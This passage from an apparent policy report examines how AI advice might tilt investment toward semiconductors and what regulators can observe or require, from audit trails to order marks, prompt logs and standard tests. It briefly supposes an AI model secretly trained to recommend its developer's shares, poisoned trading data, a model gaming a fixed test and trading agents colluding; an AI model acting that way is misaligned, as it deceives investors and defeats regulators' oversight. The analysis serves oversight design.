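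In the middle case, AI advice raises semiconductor prices by no more than half a per cent, which is far too little to detect in a sector whose leading company can lose more than a fifth of its value in a month. It is also too little to change whether most factories get built. The top of the high case would matter, since a 10% price rise was about enough for the project in the earlier example to break even. The estimate depends most on the tilt. Raising the tilt from 5 points to 25 in the middle case increases extra demand from $10 billion to $50 billion, but if most users ask general questions and buy index funds, extra demand could be close to zero.

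Funds that openly use AI add little to these totals. If the funds in ESMA's group put 25 percentage points more of their €13 billion into semiconductors than a neutral investor would, they would hold about €3 billion more of the sector. Professional managers who use AI for research without saying so control far more money, but no available data show how much AI changes what they buy.

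## What can financial regulators see, and what can they require?

Regulators can see most orders on stock exchanges within about a day, but their records don't show whether a chatbot suggested an order. They can demand tests and records from brokers and trading firms, but they have little authority over a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about shares.

### What the records contain

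| Record | Who supplies it | How quickly | Does it reveal AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers and exchanges | By 8 a.m. the next trading day | No |
| US Form 13F | Managers with at least $100 million in listed US securities | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter | No |
| EU and UK transaction reports | Investment firms | By the end of the next working day | Only as a code for one of the firm's own algorithms |
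| EU and UK order records | Exchanges, which keep them for five years | When a regulator asks | Only that an algorithm generated the order |
| EU and UK retail fund reports | Fund managers | Two months after each half-year, four months after each full year | No |

The Consolidated Audit Trail records each order in US shares and listed options from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled, and links it to a customer account. Since 2025 the SEC has let brokers leave out individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, but the account code remains. Regulators can therefore add up what individuals bought in each sector, but they can't tell which of them had consulted a chatbot, because an order placed after reading an AI answer looks the same as one placed after reading a newspaper article.

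European transaction reports identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the one that carried it out. If both a person and an algorithm took part, the firm decides which was mainly responsible. A language model that chose the trade would appear under an algorithm code, but so would a simple program that buys whenever a price falls by 2%. A fund manager who asks a chatbot for ideas but makes the decision would appear as a person. When a customer makes the decision, the firm leaves the field blank, so the reports don't show whether a household followed AI advice.

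Disclosures of holdings are slower and less detailed. If a manager buys semiconductor shares on 2 January, they may not appear on Form 13F until mid-May, and they will never appear if the manager sells them before the end of March.

### Why surveillance alerts miss a slow tilt

Market surveillance software searches orders for patterns that resemble known kinds of abuse. A spoofing alert might flag an account that places a large buy order, sells a small amount after the price rises, and cancels the large order within seconds. The user sets the thresholds, such as a cancelled order ten times the size of the sale and three occurrences in a day. Other alerts flag accounts that bought shortly before a takeover announcement, or that traded with themselves to inflate a share's trading volume. An analyst reviews each alert, and in the EU and UK the firm must report reasonable suspicions to the regulator.

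A sector tilt has none of these features. Suppose 50,000 customers each put an extra $200 a month into semiconductor shares on a chatbot's advice. Together they invest an extra $10 million a month, but no single account shows unusual activity, and each broker may see only a fraction of the accounts.

A regulator could instead set an alert on the total for the sector. Suppose AI advice raises individuals' daily net buying by a tenth of its normal day-to-day variation. An alert that triggers at four times the normal variation would almost never catch this. Averaging over many days is more precise, because the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of days. But the extra buying would still take about 400 trading days to reach two standard errors, and longer if heavy buying on one day tends to continue the next. Even then, the alert wouldn't show what caused the buying.

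### The legal gap

Market abuse law targets deception and manipulation, and advice law targets the firms that regulators license. Some forms of steering fall under neither:

| Situation | Market abuse law | Advice law |
|---|---|---|
| A promoter plants false claims that chatbots repeat | Probably applies | Usually doesn't |
| A broker's AI assistant favours products that earn the broker more | May apply if it misleads investors | Applies if it makes recommendations |
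| A trading firm's AI agents all buy the same sector | Applies only if their trading is abusive | Doesn't apply |
| A general chatbot accidentally favours a sector | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't |

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans behaviour that gives false or misleading signals about a share. According to AFM, the regulation's phrase "any other behaviour" may need a new interpretation to cover people who poison the data that trading models use. The same regulation requires those who publish investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose conflicts of interest, but only if they are identifiable persons. EU advice rules reserve personalised investment advice for authorised firms. AFM concludes that general-purpose chatbots currently fall outside both sets of rules, and suggests standard disclosures when people use them for investment advice. These disclosures would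 tell users that the answer isn't regulated advice, but they wouldn't reveal or reduce a tilt in it.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice or trading.

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of advising others about securities for pay, with an exception for genuine publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exception to newsletters that gave every reader the same impersonal advice. Chatbots are hard to classify because they tailor their answers to the user, as an adviser does, but their developers sell a general service and may earn nothing extra from questions about shares. The distinction also matters to brokers such as Robinhood, which takes the position that hosting agents isn't financial advice.

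A developer that secretly trained a model to recommend shares the developer owned could face a fraud or manipulation case in any of these jurisdictions. Investigators would need evidence of what the developer knew, as they did in the Schwab case.

### The US proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered part of this gap. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to check for conflicts of interest before using technology with investors to predict or guide their behaviour, and to keep records of their evaluations and tests. If a tool put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

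Critics objected mainly that the proposal's definition of technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. Firms argued that they would have to examine thousands of harmless tools, and that they were already required to act in customers' interests. Supporters replied that software can learn to exploit customers in ways that no manager planned or noticed. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

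Even if the rule had taken effect, it would not have covered much of the steering problem. It would have covered an assistant that recommended technology shares because the broker earned more from them, but not one that recommended them because of its training data. It also would not have applied to a general chatbot whose developer was neither a broker nor an adviser.

### What regulators are working on

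Most official work on AI in markets concerns sudden disruption. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall also said the Bank would usually raise any concerns first with the firms involved and then with regulators. Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) that Hall warned in a November 2026 speech that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

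That month, the committee judged that the most important financial functions still made limited use of agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported.

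Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents reacting alike could make a crisis worse. She said regulators therefore need to observe and contain the behaviour of the whole market as well as check each firm's models. She also said that relying on a person to approve an agent's every action is unlikely to be realistic.

The Bank is studying this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers are language models and others follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. A separate BIS outline, also called *Project Logos*, lists tests of what makes decisions correlated, what amplifies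 them under stress, and which interventions change them.

Because the agents choose whole portfolios, Project Logos could produce official evidence on sector tilts as well as panics, but BIS has not said it will report results by sector. The project can't show how much real money follows such models.

Breeden suggested that the simulations could test two remedies. One is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The other is a market-wide switch that limits or stops trading if faulty models cause a collapse. US exchanges similarly halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Such a switch would not stop a sector from slowly attracting too much money, because no single day's trading would trigger it.

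AFM focuses more on who is responsible for an agent. It proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. It also proposes that an agent's regulatory status should pass to any agent it creates. According to AFM, if agents began trading directly with one another outside exchanges, the arrangement might need a licence as a trading venue.

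Firms that use trading algorithms in the EU must already test them before use, monitor them in real time, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and review their systems every year. These requirements apply whether or not an algorithm uses AI, and AFM notes that ESMA holds firms fully responsible for the AI they use. AFM also wants the tests to cover synchronised behaviour, but a single firm can't easily test for this because it doesn't have its rivals' models.

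Other authorities have so far mostly applied existing rules. The FCA relies on general duties, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and since 2025 has let firms test AI systems with support from its staff. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. IOSCO's 2021 guidance asks regulators to make firms test algorithms before use and monitor them afterwards. The Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which according to Business Quarter cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incidents. These steps make it easier to hold a firm responsible for a faulty system, but none of them measures whether many properly run systems favour the same sector.

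### Shared suppliers

Regulators have better data on which companies supply AI to financial firms than on what the AI recommends. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 survey, the top three accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网, though the categories may not match exactly. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A regulator that asks such a firm why its model tends to recommend technology shares may therefore learn very little.

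The UK can put important suppliers under direct oversight as "critical third parties", but the Treasury had not yet designated any by April 2026, according to Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The regime is meant to limit the damage if a supplier's service fails. A model that runs normally but recommends too many semiconductor shares would not count as a service failure.

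Supervisors often use the same models as the firms they oversee. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms and 48% of the regulators it surveyed used OpenAI's models, while 24% of the regulators used no such models at all. Breeden wrote that the Bank of England uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and is exploring language models that extract data from documents and let supervisors search it in plain language. These tools could help a supervisor read thousands of fund reports, but a model that is biased towards optimism about technology may fail to flag a report with the same bias. A supervisor should check a sample by hand or with a model from another supplier, though errors are also correlated across suppliers' models.

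AFM also warns that if a firm uses a language model to prepare its regulatory reports, the model may fill gaps with plausible but false details. It says firms shouldn't treat the output as evidence unless they can trace it to the original data and a person has reviewed it.

### Marking orders that come from AI

The most direct way to fill the gap in trading records would be to mark each order that an AI system placed. Exchanges have done this for simpler programs. CME, the largest US futures exchange operator, requires firms to say whether each electronic order was manual or automated, and India's regulator has adopted rules requiring individuals' algorithmic orders to carry an identifier from the exchange.

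The mark's usefulness would depend on how it was defined. If it covered every order that AI had influenced, firms would mark nearly everything to be safe. A better mark would separate orders that an agent placed by itself from those it proposed and a person approved, and would identify the underlying model. Brokers that host agents already have this information. Robinhood, for example, has separate accounts for them. With these marks, a regulator could add up the agents' trades by sector and compare them with other customers' trades, or calculate Kohli's fragility index.

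Changing reporting systems is expensive, and brokers have gone to court over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Where an account belongs to a single agent, marking the account once would cost less than marking every order. The mark would also add little private information if only regulators could see it. Publishing the marks would be riskier because other traders could learn to anticipate the agents' orders.

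The most serious objection to marking orders is that a customer can avoid the mark by copying a chatbot's suggestion into an ordinary order. Many people would do this without meaning to evade anything, because that is how they normally use chatbots. Marks would therefore measure delegated trading well but miss nearly all trading based on a chatbot's advice. They are still worth introducing while agents are new, because regulators would then have records from before agents became common.

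### Keeping prompts and answers

A log can show why an AI system placed an order, while a mark on the order shows only that one did. FINRA has suggested that brokers keep prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. For trading algorithms, the AFM would add the retraining history, changes to the objective, and any staff interventions. With these records, auditors could run the replay tests described earlier.

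Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping conversation logs, and making them secure and searchable would cost more. A million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each come to about 7.3 terabytes a year, which a firm could store for less than $200 a month at typical cloud prices. Also saving a megabyte of web pages and data with every answer would take about 50 times as much space.

The privacy objection is stronger, because people tell a financial assistant about illnesses, divorces and debts. Firms could keep the logs themselves, delete them after a fixed period, and remove names before giving a sample to a regulator. A detailed account of someone's finances may still identify them without a name, so regulators would also need limits on who could read the sample and for what purpose.

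Staff could avoid the logs by using a personal chatbot on their phones. Regulators have seen this problem with private messaging apps. Since 2021, the SEC has fined firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that employees sent on such apps. Fines that large give firms a reason to enforce record-keeping rules, but they don't help with customers, who can use any chatbot they like.

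### Standard tests before release

Regulators could require an AI product to undergo a standard set of swap tests before customers use it, and again after major updates. The tests would use invented companies, so they would raise few privacy problems. Using the same tests would also let regulators compare products, which is difficult when every firm designs its own.

A developer can train a model to do well on a fixed test without changing how it answers customers. Keeping some questions secret, replacing them often and adding samples of real conversations would make this harder. The cost of testing could favour large firms, but small firms that use the same model could reduce it by sharing the results for that model and testing only their own instructions and data.

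A pass mark could itself do harm. If every assistant had to stay close to the same benchmark, their advice would become more alike, and the regulator would in effect be choosing everyone's portfolio. Requiring firms to publish the tilt they measured, without setting a limit, would be safer. Customers and researchers could then see whether the tilts of popular products cancelled out or pointed the same way.

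Regulators can start testing public chatbots without new powers, because anyone can put questions to one. A regulator could run the same test every month on the most popular chatbots and keep the answers. This would miss products that only a broker's customers can use, and it would not show how many people followed the advice.

### Usage reports from AI providers

Only the developers know how many people ask their chatbots about investing. They could publish a monthly report giving the number of these conversations in each country, the sectors the chatbots recommended, and the dates of model updates and outages. Researchers would then no longer have to guess how much people use chatbots for this purpose or how strongly the answers favor certain sectors, and they could use the dates for natural experiments.

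Such a report would require analysing private conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published statistics on how people use their chatbots, using software to sort the conversations so that staff didn't have to read them. A report on investing could use the same method and leave out small groups. The software will misclassify some conversations, so the developer should also publish its error rates on a sample of conversations that users have agreed to let people check.

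Developers may object that the figures would help competitors, but delaying publication by a few months would partly solve that. The cost of reporting matters more for small developers, and a regulator could exempt them without losing much data, because a few chatbots attract most of the traffic. Evasion is harder to prevent. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, and a developer whose model works inside a broker's app may not know what the app is for, so the broker would have to report that use instead.

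Financial regulators would probably need new legislation to demand these reports from companies they don't license. A voluntary agreement would be quicker, but a company that found a large tilt would have a reason to withdraw.

### Pooling data without revealing customers

AI usage reports don't include trades, and brokers' records contain few signs of AI use. Brokers that host agents could pool their data and give a regulator the total purchases in each sector by AI users and by other customers, without revealing any customer's trades or any single broker's total.

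One method is for each pair of brokers to agree on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it. In this invented example, in millions of dollars, A and B agree on 300, A and C on 120, and B and C on 70:

| Broker | True net buying by AI users | Adjustment | Figure sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +300 +120 | 460 |
| B | −10 | −300 +70 | −240 |
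| C | 20 | −120 −70 | −170 |
| Total | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The regulator learns that AI users bought a net $50 million of the sector, but the figure any one broker submits is meaningless by itself. With only three brokers, two could work out the third's true figure by subtracting their combined purchases from the total, so a real pool should be larger.

The total can still reveal something about a customer who trades very large amounts. To prevent this, the brokers could count no more than $10,000 from each customer and add a small random error to the total. With a standard differential privacy setting, the error would typically be about $14,000, which is trivial compared with $50 million. Each new figure published about the same customers weakens the protection, so the regulator would have to limit the number of figures. The cap also excludes most of the trading by wealthy customers, who may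 matter most for prices. The regulator could publish the capped figure and keep a more complete one for its own use.

Building such a system would take time, and brokers would have to agree on how to define a sector and an AI user. A broker could also send a false figure, and the random numbers would hide it. In the US, regulators could check the brokers' combined totals for all customers against the Consolidated Audit Trail, but not how those totals split between AI users and other customers.

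That division would also be incomplete, because brokers can't see which customers ask an outside chatbot. Regulators could recruit volunteers to share both their trades and their chatbot conversations about investing, which would directly connect what a chatbot recommended with what its users bought. However, volunteers may differ from other investors, and they may behave differently when they know they are being watched.
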